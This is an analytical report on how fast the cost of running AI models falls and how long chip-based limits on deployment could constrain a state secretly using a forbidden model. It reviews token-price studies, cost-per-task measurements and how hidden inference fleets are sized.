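# The falling cost of running AI models and how long limits on deployment can last

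## What it takes to run a model, and why that might limit a cheating state

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the code that uses them. Developers train the model once, using computing power to adjust the weights until it performs well. After that, anyone who has the weights can run the model to get answers, computer code or other output. Running the model is called inference, and every run uses chip time. The price of inference at a given level of ability has fallen several-fold a year.

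The falling cost of running AI models matters for arms control. Researchers have drafted international agreements to restrict the most dangerous AI systems, but a government could sign one and then cheat. It could easily hide a model, which fits on a hard drive, but using the model widely takes a large number of specialised chips, which are harder to hide. The need for chips may therefore limit what a cheating state can do, even if it has the forbidden model. But the number of chips needed for a given amount of work keeps shrinking. How long the limit can last depends on how fast that number shrinks, and published studies give quite different rates.

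### Tokens, batches and memory

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Answering a request takes two steps that put different loads on the hardware. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens at once, since they are available from the start. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This division is standard in the engineering literature, for instance in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022).

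At each decoding step, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do one multiplication and one addition per weight. Fetching the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic. For example, a small model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each has 16 gigabytes of weights. On an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that the field uses as its standard unit of computing power, reading those weights takes about 5 milliseconds at the published speeds, and the arithmetic takes about 16 microseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

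Providers get round this by batching. The chip handles many requests together, reads the weights once and uses them for every request in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the formula for the simplest case, a model on one chip with short prompts that uses all its weights for every token:

> chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and (2 × N) / C

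Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the speed at which the chip reads memory, and C its arithmetic speed. Requests in a batch share the time spent reading memory, but each needs its own arithmetic. The cost per token therefore falls as the batch grows, until arithmetic takes as long as reading memory, at about 300 requests in the H100 example. Larger batches make users wait longer without saving the provider money.

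Real servers fall well short of this ideal, partly because of the key-value cache, a running record of the text so far that the model keeps for each request. The chip rereads the cache at every step of decode, and since no two requests share one, batching doesn't reduce the reading needed per request. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, reports that the cache of a long conversation can be about as large as the weights, and that it limits writing speed more than the size of the model does. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) found similar evidence in tests on the model GPT-3, where faster arithmetic sped up prefill a good deal and decode hardly at all. Analysts convert chips of different makes into H100-equivalents by computing power, so two fleets with the same count may write tokens at quite different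 rates.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so providers split it over several, which exchange results at every layer of the model. Erdil finds that for large models the delay in these exchanges limits the speed for a single user more than memory does. In his simplified model, the maximum speed for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, is 234 tokens per second on about 26 H100s. Providers mostly run slower than they could, because faster service often means smaller batches, which produce fewer tokens per chip.

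### The training limit and the deployment limit

Much of the work on verifying AI agreements concerns training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the existing rules on computing power as "a governance of training", because their thresholds refer to the computation used to make a model. This focus makes sense because training an advanced model is conspicuous: it ties up hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, with fast links between them, for weeks or months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips log occasional snapshots of their memory, so that inspectors could check a sample of them for traces of a forbidden training run. He saw little hope of control after training, because anyone with the weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. Inference can run on such cards because it needs far less traffic between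 chips, and Shavit thought that policing people's own computers would be unacceptable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also focus mainly on large training runs and expect governance to become much harder once the danger comes from running existing models.

The deployment argument starts from the case where a state already has the forbidden model, because it trained the model before signing, stole it, or downloaded it while it was public. Even then, the state still has to run the model.

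In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that somebody who steals a model's weights saves the cost of training but still pays for every token. He reckons that at anything like the scale on which leading companies run their models, running costs would make up most of the thief's bill and far exceed the cost of training the stolen model. In a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he calls the number of copies that an owner can run at once "a key parameter for AI governance", where a copy is one running instance of the model, working on one stream of tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that a developer that has just finished training could run "millions" of copies on the same chips. If each copy needed a hundred times more computing power, those chips could take on only 1% as many tasks.

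The same reasoning applies to a government that has hidden a model from inspectors, with two cautions. First, Ord was considering a scenario in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 (GPT-5 in the revised version) and developers improve their models by letting them compute for longer on each request. He expects more ambiguous effects if the extra computing goes into training instead. Second, his argument covers only a thief who wants to use the model at scale. Someone who wants a handful of answers, say on how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, needs very few chips. Ord thinks longer computation may even make that risk worse, because it makes more models capable enough to help.

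So Shavit and Ord do not really contradict each other, since one had in mind a criminal with a single copy of a model and the other an organisation with a great many. The deployment argument depends on the claim that the worst things a state could do with a hidden model require running it at large scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give examples that plausibly do, including disinformation farms, cyber attack operations and unsafe AI research, all conducted out of public view. They designed their verification methods for activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, including deployment, and they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous without running at scale. How much computing power each of these activities would need is mostly guesswork. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024)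 contains only the general claim that wider deployment takes more computing power and will probably have more impact, both good and bad.

The other premise is that chips are hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief mostly about training, supports this by noting that chips are physical objects, sit in large clusters that draw attention, and cannot be copied like data, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. These points are true, but they hold best for very large numbers of chips. Scher and Thiergart think that a state which already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, with each cluster using about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Chips have also been smuggled in bulk, with a median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China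 through 2025 in breach of American export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

### The size of a covert fleet

The undeclared chips that a state would need to run a hidden model for some purpose are its covert fleet. A simple formula gives the number:

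> chips = (copies × tokens per second per copy) / (throughput per chip × utilisation)

In a made-up example, 10,000 copies of a model that each write 50 tokens per second produce 500,000 tokens per second in total. If each chip can write 1,000 tokens per second across its whole batch and is busy half the time, running the copies takes 1,000 chips.

The number of copies depends on what the state wants to do. Cheaper inference doesn't change that number, except that a government may want more copies if they cost less to run.

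Tokens per second per copy is the speed at which each copy works. Speed can partly be traded for the number of copies. Ord notes that if each task needs a hundred times more computing, the result can be a hundredth as many copies or copies that work a hundred times more slowly, and the same amount of work gets done each day either way. The top line of the formula is therefore easier to think of as tasks per second times tokens per task. Cheaper inference shrinks it only if the model uses fewer tokens per task.

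Most of the measured progress is in throughput per chip, the number of tokens one chip produces per second across all the requests it is handling. For a given chip, throughput depends on the model, the length of the prompts, the batch size and the speed users want. A hidden fleet working through a long queue of jobs can run slowly with full batches, so it may get more out of each chip than a commercial service whose customers expect an answer within seconds. But a state running only a few copies cannot fill its batches, so each token takes more chip time, and an estimate based on the throughput of a busy commercial server will understate how many chips the state needs.

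Utilisation, the share of time that the chips are busy, depends on how steadily work arrives, and technical progress does little to change it. Automated jobs can keep chips busy through the night, but a chat service for one country's office workers cannot.

However little work there is, the fleet needs at least enough chips to hold one copy of the model in memory, with room for its cache. Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter takes 140 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80, so the minimum is two chips. The number of chips needed is the larger of this minimum and the formula's result. Faster software will not lower the minimum, which hardly matters for a fleet of thousands but may set the number of chips for a state that wants a few copies of a very large model.

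### Three meanings of "cheaper"

People who say that inference is getting cheaper may mean different things, and each affects the covert fleet in its own way.

A falling cost may mean that the same model has become cheaper to serve. Better software, newer chips and storing the weights with fewer bits all do this by raising throughput per chip. Storing the weights with fewer bits also reduces the minimum memory needed to run the model. If a cheating state's hidden chips are ones it kept back when the agreement began, and the agreement succeeds in controlling new production, the state benefits from better software but not from newer chips.

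Falling costs may mean that a smaller model can now do what only a larger one could do before. This is the most troublesome kind of progress for a treaty, because it both raises throughput and reduces the minimum number of chips needed to run the model. But stealing the larger model's weights doesn't give a state the smaller model. It must train a new one, make one from the outputs of a larger model (distillation), or download one that somebody else has published. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the computing power needed to *train* a model to a given level about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. The estimate indicates how easily a state could make a new model, but only indirectly how many chips it would need to run one.

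Or they may mean that the same task takes fewer tokens, which reduces the top line of the formula. But the number of tokens can also rise, because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times more inference on a task can improve the result as much as three to ten times more training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. A state with a weaker model can therefore make up for some of the missing ability by using more tokens, but it needs more chips to do so.

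The three effects multiply. If in one year software doubled throughput, a new model matched the old one with half the compute per token, and tasks took half the tokens, the same work would need one-eighth as many chips. A study that measured only one of these changes would correctly report a factor of two.

All of this holds for a fixed level of ability. The best model of the day can stay expensive to run, and Scher and Thiergart note that those with the most computing power may go on having the most capable systems. A deployment limit should therefore last longer against a cheating state trying to keep up with the frontier than against one seeking a particular dangerous ability, which gets cheaper to run every year.

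### Why a price is not a chip count

Most of the public evidence consists of prices, because companies publish what they charge per million tokens but not how many chips they use. Converting a price into chip time requires two more numbers, the hourly cost of a chip and the seller's markup. Erdil's comparison uses Llama 3 70B, whose output the company Fireworks sold in 2024 for about 90 cents per million tokens, and assumes that an H100 rented for $2 an hour. If Fireworks charged exactly its rental cost, a million tokens took 0.45 chip-hours, which means each chip produced about 620 tokens per second. If it charged twice its cost, which is about the most that Erdil thinks likely, each chip produced about 1,230 tokens per second, and Fireworks needed half as many chips for the same output.

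That is a favourable case, because several companies sell the same open model on chips that anyone can rent. For a closed model, outsiders usually know neither its size nor the markup, and the company may be selling at a loss to win customers. Prices can also change when the number of chips needed does not. If H100 rents halve because supply is plentiful, tokens get cheaper, but a hidden fleet has to be as large as before. The number of chips can also change when the price does not. A new chip that works twice as fast and rents for twice as much halves the number needed without changing the price of tokens.

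## What token prices show

Most measurements of how fast inference gets cheaper use prices. Researchers usually choose a fixed level of ability, typically a well-known model's earlier benchmark score. They then find the cheapest model on sale at each later date that scores at least as well, and calculate how many times cheaper that level became per year. Published estimates range from under 2x to 900x per year. The lowest come from a study that did not hold ability fixed, and the highest from a trend that lasted seven months.

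### Tenfold a year

The best-known early estimate is that the price of a given level of performance falls 10x a year. It comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), published in November 2024 on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Appenzeller measured performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and used the Internet Archive to find old prices for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models. When GPT-3 became publicly accessible in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42 on the exam, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later the hosting company Together.ai sold a small open model with the same score, Llama 3.2 3B, for $0.06. At a score of 83, a little below GPT-4's, the price fell 62-fold between March 2023 and November 2024, or about 12x a year.

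Appenzeller, an investor, based this estimate on one benchmark and three families of models. He acknowledged that developers may have trained their models on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose. He also thought the decline might slow, because it was unclear how much more some of its causes, such as quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits), could lower prices. He pointed out that the price of the best models had not fallen. OpenAI's best model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

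### Epoch AI's median of 50x

In March 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a larger study with the same design. They used six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), two sets of mathematics problems, the coding test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by having people compare two answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which.

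On each benchmark, every model that had set a new record became a threshold. The team then went through all the models in order of release and kept one whenever it met the threshold at a lower price than any earlier model that had done so. The price was an average that gave input tokens three times the weight of output tokens. Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

> ln(price) = a − b × years, so the annual reduction factor is e^b

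Each of the 21 trends is a fit to at least four prices. Prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x.

The headline example is GPT-4's score on the science questions, 33%. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo matched the score for $15 that November. In the spring of 2024, Mistral Large matched it for $6, Claude 3 Haiku for $0.50 and Gemini 1.5 Flash for $0.13. Phi 4, a small open model from Microsoft, did so for $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted line falls 40x a year, while the actual prices fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 26x a year. The line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's real price and ends below Phi 4's. The fall was also uneven. The price dropped about 115-fold in the six months to May 2024, then hardly moved over the next seven.

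The price of matching GPT-4 also fell at very different rates on different benchmarks. All the trends below start at $37.50 in 2023. Epoch AI reports the 40x rate, and the other rates are calculated from its fitted prices.

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Last model in the series | Annual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.18 (February 2025) | about 16x |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B, $0.10 (July 2024) | about 36x |
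| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi 4, $0.12 (December 2024) | 40x |
| MATH, hardest problems | 23% | Phi 4, $0.12 (December 2024) | about 70x |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 points | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, $0.07 (October 2024) | about 77x |

The median of 50x comes from 21 overlapping trends, and it would shift with a different choice of benchmarks. The trends are not independent, since nine of them end at Phi 4.

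The 900x figure is the yearly rate of decline in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions, and it depends heavily on one model, Phi 4. It was fitted to four prices: $7.50 in May 2024, $6 in June, $2.19 in September and $0.12 in December. The price fell about 60-fold over those seven months, and the fit extended that rate to a full year. The December price is for Phi 4, which qualified because it scored 53%, exactly level with GPT-4o. If it had scored one point less, the next models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same method would have given about 150x. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on this test at around three points.

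When the team dropped every price from before January 2024 and refitted the lines, the median rose from 50x to 200x. Rates rose even for levels of ability that models had reached before 2024, so the team concluded that price falls had recently sped up across the board. It was less clear, they said, that the fastest drops would persist, because all of them had occurred within the past year. There are two more reasons for caution. A line fitted to less than a year of prices can easily come out very steep, as the 900x did. The team also observed that developers seem to have used knowledge of the benchmarks in training more often since 2024, when the rates rose.

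The analysis leaves out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a price per token makes them look cheaper than they are to use. For the other models, the cost of running a whole benchmark fell at a similar pace to the price per token in the six trends tested. The largest gap was 200x against 400x a year.

### Slower rates in 2026

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds much slower price declines over a longer period. Du compiled 62 launch prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into three tiers by price and market position, and fitted an exponential decline to the input prices in each tier. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (below $0.50 per million tokens) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models ($0.50 to $5), or annual reductions of about 1.9x and 1.6x. Flagship models (above $5) showed no real trend, since the fitted curve accounts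 for only 3% of the variation in their prices. The other two fits are also loose, accounting for 19% and 31% of the variation.

These figures and the 50x can both be right because they measure different things. When a model as good as GPT-4 goes on sale for $0.12, Du counts it as one more economy model. The large falls in Epoch AI's data happen when an ability once found only in an expensive tier becomes available in a cheap one, and a curve fitted within a tier misses that. Du's half-lives show how fast prices fall for a customer who always buys the current mid-range model, whatever it can do. They are little help in estimating what a state would pay for one particular dangerous ability, though the flat flagship prices do suggest that keeping up with the frontier stays expensive.

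Du also calculated how much quality a dollar buys, using a rough score from 0 to 100 for each model. Quality per dollar rose 2.1-fold from early 2023 to early 2024, 4.1-fold over the rest of 2024, and only 4% over the following year. This suggests that the rapid gains behind the fastest trends were over by the end of 2024. I would not rely heavily on this result, because a score capped at 100 cannot show much progress among models already near the top.

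Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, calculates a price decline of about 2x a year by comparing GPT-3's $60 per million input tokens in 2020 with the $1 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model, in July 2026. Again, the two models differ greatly in ability. His comparison of Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier, is more informative. Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, one fifth of GPT-5.5's $5 and $30.

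Whether Luna matched GPT-5.5 depends on the test. Of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both models, Luna scored higher on nine and lower on fourteen. Its nine wins included seven of the ten benchmarks that Kaliaperumal classes as agentic or professional work, such as fixing software or drafting business documents. It trailed on hard science questions, competition mathematics and images, and scored 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5% on recalling details from long documents. These results could support the claim that flagship ability became five times cheaper in eleven weeks for office work, but not for searching long documents. Most of the scores are OpenAI's own. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 85.1% for GPT-5.5, while Kaliaperumal's reconstruction from an independent tester's data gave 82.6%.

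### Launches since September 2026

The companies have kept cutting prices since then, and they make the same kind of comparison in their announcements. The claims about ability in this table are the companies' own.

| New model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | The company's comparison | Ratio of token prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) | $4 / $20 | Matches Claude Fable 5.1 ($10 / $50) on most tasks | 2.5x |
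| GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | $0.10 / $0.50 | Better than GPT-5.6 Luna ($1 / $6 at launch) | 10x to 12x |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (autumn) | $2 / $10 | Nearly matches GPT-6 Astra ($10 / $50) on coding, computer use and professional work | 5x |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | $8 / $40 | Better than GPT-6 Astra ($10 / $50) | 1.25x |

The figures for Anthropic's two models come from Caijing's *同日推出"廉价模型"，OpenAI和Anthropic开打"价格战* (2026). *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the figures for Luna and describes the new prices as half the old ones or less. The tenfold gap in the table is wider because it starts from Luna's launch price in July, and OpenAI had cut its prices several times in the meantime.

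GPT-6 Luna costs one fiftieth of what GPT-5.5 cost in April for input, and one sixtieth for output. Taken together, OpenAI's comparisons suggest that Luna can do the professional work that GPT-5.5 did. If so, the price of that level of performance fell 50-fold in five months. But this inference combines two sets of the company's own benchmarks, and Luna lost on most tests in the first set.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims the model has "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price, and Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models' price lists. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that Sol equals Astra on a software engineering test and comes within 2.1 points of it on computer use. But on a test of scientific computing, Astra keeps the highest score, 68.1%, at an average of $23.80 per task against Sol's $5.47. Sol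 has not caught up on this test, which would be the most relevant one for a treaty on scientific uses of AI.

Token prices can also understate a fall in cost, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of these models. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* puts the cut in standard token prices at 20%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The 20% cut explains only a small part of that saving. The rest must come from other changes, such as fewer tokens per task or more use of cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse at a discount. OpenAI cut the price of cached input by 60%, and on another of its tests the model wrote 22% fewer output tokens. A price series that averages only standard input and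 output rates would show a fall of 1.25x.

### What can move a price besides chips

A company can lower its price because serving the model takes less chip time, or because it has decided to earn less on each token. The September launches offer evidence of both. Franzen reports that OpenAI credited improvements in inference and caching for its lower prices. But OpenAI and Anthropic also released their cheaper models within hours of each other, which *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) calls a price war. Caijing reports that open-weight models from China were taking customers from both companies, that OpenAI saw price cuts as a way to revive its growth, and that Anthropic wanted more customers before going public. Companies in this position might well accept thin margins or sell at a loss for a while. Outsiders can't tell how much of the price cut came from each cause.

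The clearest case of a price changing independently of running costs comes from reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling a rival model, R1, for $0.55. Du argues that OpenAI's price must have reflected market power, since no firm could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to run. This reasoning holds only if DeepSeek was covering its costs, and the two models were not the same. Still, it is hard to believe that the chip time needed for reasoning fell 27-fold in a few months.

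Higher margins can also raise prices. OpenAI priced GPT-4.5 at $75 and $150 in February 2025, about 30 times as much as GPT-4o, while running models was generally getting cheaper. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had driven the price falls in its data, but it did not model the causes.

Tuning models to the tests is a separate problem, and it probably makes price falls look larger than they are. If a developer trains a small model on material close to a benchmark, the model can match a larger one's score without being as useful. Kaliaperumal describes a possible case. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in unfamiliar environments, where the previous record was 7.8%. On a different set of puzzles of the same kind, it did no better than its rivals, within the margin of error. Benchmarks also mislead without any tuning. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3.5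 Turbo beats the original GPT-4 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by 71% to 67%. "GPT-4's level" on that benchmark therefore became more than eleven times cheaper within three months because of a model from the previous generation.

The measured rate of decline also depends on the starting date. Appenzeller counted from November 2021, but Du reports that OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 at $60 since June 2020. Counting from the earlier date reduces Appenzeller's 10x a year to less than 5x. Du's headline figure is a 600-fold fall from GPT-3 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. That is about 4x a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash also outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and measured from GPT-4's input price of $30 in March 2023, the fall is 300-fold in under two years, or about 20x a year. The 20x figure comes closer to comparing models of equal ability, but GPT-4 had few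 serious competitors in March 2023, so its price then probably included a generous profit margin.

### From a 50x price fall to a number of chips

Because a price combines chip time with the hourly cost of a chip and the seller's markup, changes in the three multiply:

> fall in price = fall in chip time per token × fall in hourly chip cost × fall in markup

A covert operator needs fewer chips for the same job only if the chip time per token falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of some ability falls 50-fold in a year, while chip rents halve and sellers go from charging five times their cost to charging only their cost. Rents and markup account for a tenfold fall in price, so chip time per token has fallen only fivefold. A job that needed 10,000 hidden chips now needs 2,000, not the 200 a reader would expect from the price fall alone.

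There is reason to think that markups were large at the start of the best-known price series. At a rent of $2 an hour, the calculation for Llama 3 70B gave at least 620 tokens per second for each H100. The same calculation for GPT-4, at $37.50 per million tokens, gives 15 tokens per second if OpenAI charged only for chip time. GPT-4 was probably a much bigger model running on older chips, and its early servers may have stood idle for part of the day. Even so, a fortyfold gap is hard to explain without a substantial markup, particularly as most of the tokens in that average price are input tokens, which take less computation. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can confirm this.

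Markups cannot shrink forever, so long price series are better evidence about chip use than short ones. The thousandfold price drop that Appenzeller reported took three years. Even if GPT-3 sold for ten times its cost in 2021, the small Llama model sold at cost in 2024, and chip rents halved in between, chip time per token would still have fallen 50-fold, or nearly 4x a year. The three longest trends in Epoch AI's data, all on MMLU and lasting 1.8 to 2.9 years, show prices falling 12x to 16x a year. A treaty meant to last a decade should be planned around trends like those, with some allowance for margins, rather than a 200x median from a single year.

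A state that has hidden an older, larger model benefits from price drops like these mainly if it can also get the cheap model. Ten of Epoch AI's 21 trends end at a model whose weights anyone can download, either Phi 4 or Llama 3.1 8B. The other eleven end at versions of Gemini, which Google sells access to but whose weights it does not release. For those abilities, the falling price shows only that one company had found a way to offer them cheaply.

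## What completed tasks cost

A cheating state needs its chips to finish tasks, and the price of a token leaves out how many tokens a task takes. Someone who pays by the token pays this much for one task:

> cost per task = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

A reasoning model's output includes its working, which users pay for but often don't see. If token prices fall tenfold while the model writes four times as much, the task gets only 2.5 times cheaper. Researchers who measured cost per task have mostly found that it falls by about 5x to 13x a year, well below Epoch AI's median of 50x a year for token prices.

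### When the cheaper token costs more

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with what they cost to run on nine sets of tasks, from competition mathematics to open-ended chat. In 55 of the 252 comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use. The list price of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 78% lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but running all the tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2.

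The cause was the number of reasoning tokens. Gemini wrote about 209 million, six times as many as GPT-5.2. On one problem about a lottery, both models answered correctly in fewer than 600 visible tokens, but GPT-5.2 had first written 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 11,749. When the team set the price of reasoning tokens to zero, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

The eight models differ in ability, so these comparisons don't measure how fast costs are falling, but they do show how far off a chip estimate based on list prices can be. Repeated runs of one question by the same model also differed by up to 9.7x in reasoning tokens. These differences average out over thousands of jobs, but a state running only a few copies can't plan as precisely. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open-weight models tend to use more tokens than closed ones on similar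 tasks. A state relying on downloaded models may therefore need more chips per task than it would estimate from the bills for closed models.

Failed attempts cost money too. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost of one correct answer as

> cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds

Cost-of-pass is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five has a cost-of-pass of 50 cents. A model that costs 30 cents and succeeds nine times in ten has a lower one, 33 cents. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it leaves out the cost of checking which attempt succeeded. Checking is cheap when the output is a program that either works or doesn't, but it can be expensive when only an expert can judge the answer.

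The study tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, and counted the fee of a human expert wherever the expert would have been cheaper than the model. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a correct answer cost $14.01 with GPT-4o and $2.85 with the reasoning model o1. Although o1 charges more per token and works at greater length, its gain in accuracy outweighed the added expense. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer, or having it revise its own work, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the cost. A state stuck with a weak model would therefore probably gain more from finding a better one than from using these techniques.

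### Five to ten times cheaper a year

The most detailed measurement per task comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), by a group at MIT. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest token prices on sale. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models and their prices. The paper counts a model whose price changed as a new data point and leaves out free offers.

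The price data cover three benchmarks. The largest sample, 138 prices for 93 models, is for GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The second is a set of practice problems for AIME, an American mathematics competition. The third, SWE-bench Verified, consists of repairs to real software and has only 21 prices for 19 models.

For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

> ln(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × years, so the annual reduction factor is e^(−c)

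The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near the top, so a step from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as a step from 50% to 55%. Including the score term holds ability fixed, so c measures how fast the cost of that ability changes.

The main results use only models on the Pareto frontier, which excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. This sample suits the treaty question because a state that can choose its model has no reason to pick an excluded one.

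| Benchmark | Frontier models | 90% interval | All models | Open-weight frontier models | All open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 3.8x | 4.6x | 1.2x |
| AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 7.0x | 4.7x | 2.7x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | 1.6x | too few models | too few models |

The figures are annual reduction factors, so a value below 1x means costs rose. The software repair estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval runs from a modest price rise to a 32-fold fall. Of the three benchmarks, this one is closest to the long, many-step jobs that a hidden fleet might do, but it has the weakest evidence. Its costs also depend heavily on cached input, for which the team had only current prices.

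Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. They count all the tokens a task takes, which matters most for reasoning models; they start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period; and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The second reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI's median rose from 50x to 200x when it excluded prices from before 2024. The other two are more convincing, because Epoch AI left out reasoning models and fitted some of its trends to as few as four prices. Gundlach and colleagues also cite yearly rates from the cost-of-pass study, 3.2x on AIME problems and 24.5x on another set of mathematics questions, but these are further apart than their own figures and cover only ten months.

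### Which part of the fall saves chips

Costs per task, like token prices, fall partly because markups shrink. Gundlach and colleagues separate out this effect using open-weight models, whose prices competition should keep close to the cost of the chips. They attribute the price decline among open models to technical progress, and any additional decline among closed models to competition. They then divide the open-model trend by the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar and attribute the rest to algorithms.

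Their tables have the figures needed to calculate the split. The competition factor here is the rate for all frontier models divided by the rate for open ones, which roughly approximates their comparison with closed models.

| Benchmark | Total | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 3.2x |
| AIME | 11.7x | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.3x |

On both benchmarks, algorithms made inference about 3x cheaper a year. The two estimates agree more closely than their precision warrants, since the 90% intervals run from 1.5x to 6.8x on the science questions and from 1.4x to 7.9x in mathematics. The hardware factor is also questionable. The team took it from an Epoch AI estimate and treated it as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which is a factor of 1.43x. But the estimate's title gives a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, which is 1.3x. With that figure,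 algorithms would account for about 3.5x.

"Algorithms" covers whatever the other two factors don't explain, including smaller models that match larger ones, better serving software, and shorter answers. Because costs are measured per benchmark, the 3x already includes savings from using fewer tokens, and multiplying it by a separate estimate of those savings would count them twice. The 3x would also include any fall in margins at companies that host open models, and any effect of tuning models to the tests.

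Gundlach and colleagues cite *Intelligence per Watt* as support. This study of energy use found a 3.1x gain with hardware held constant, but the gain took from 2023 to 2025, so it was less than 2x a year.

Algorithms are the only one of the three factors that helps a state limited to the chips it kept back when the treaty began. If algorithms improve 3.2x a year, a job that needed 10,000 of those chips would need about 3,100 a year later. The 3.2x figure comes from open models, so the state could download these improvements as long as people keep publishing new models.

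The average open model improved much more slowly. In the sample of all open-weight models, the cost of a given score on the science questions fell only 1.2x a year, and it would have risen slightly without cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues think developers were often aiming at something else, such as fast responses or abilities the benchmark doesn't test. To benefit from the faster rate, a state would need to keep finding the best models for its purpose. That should not be hard when scores are public, but it might be for an ability that nobody measures openly.

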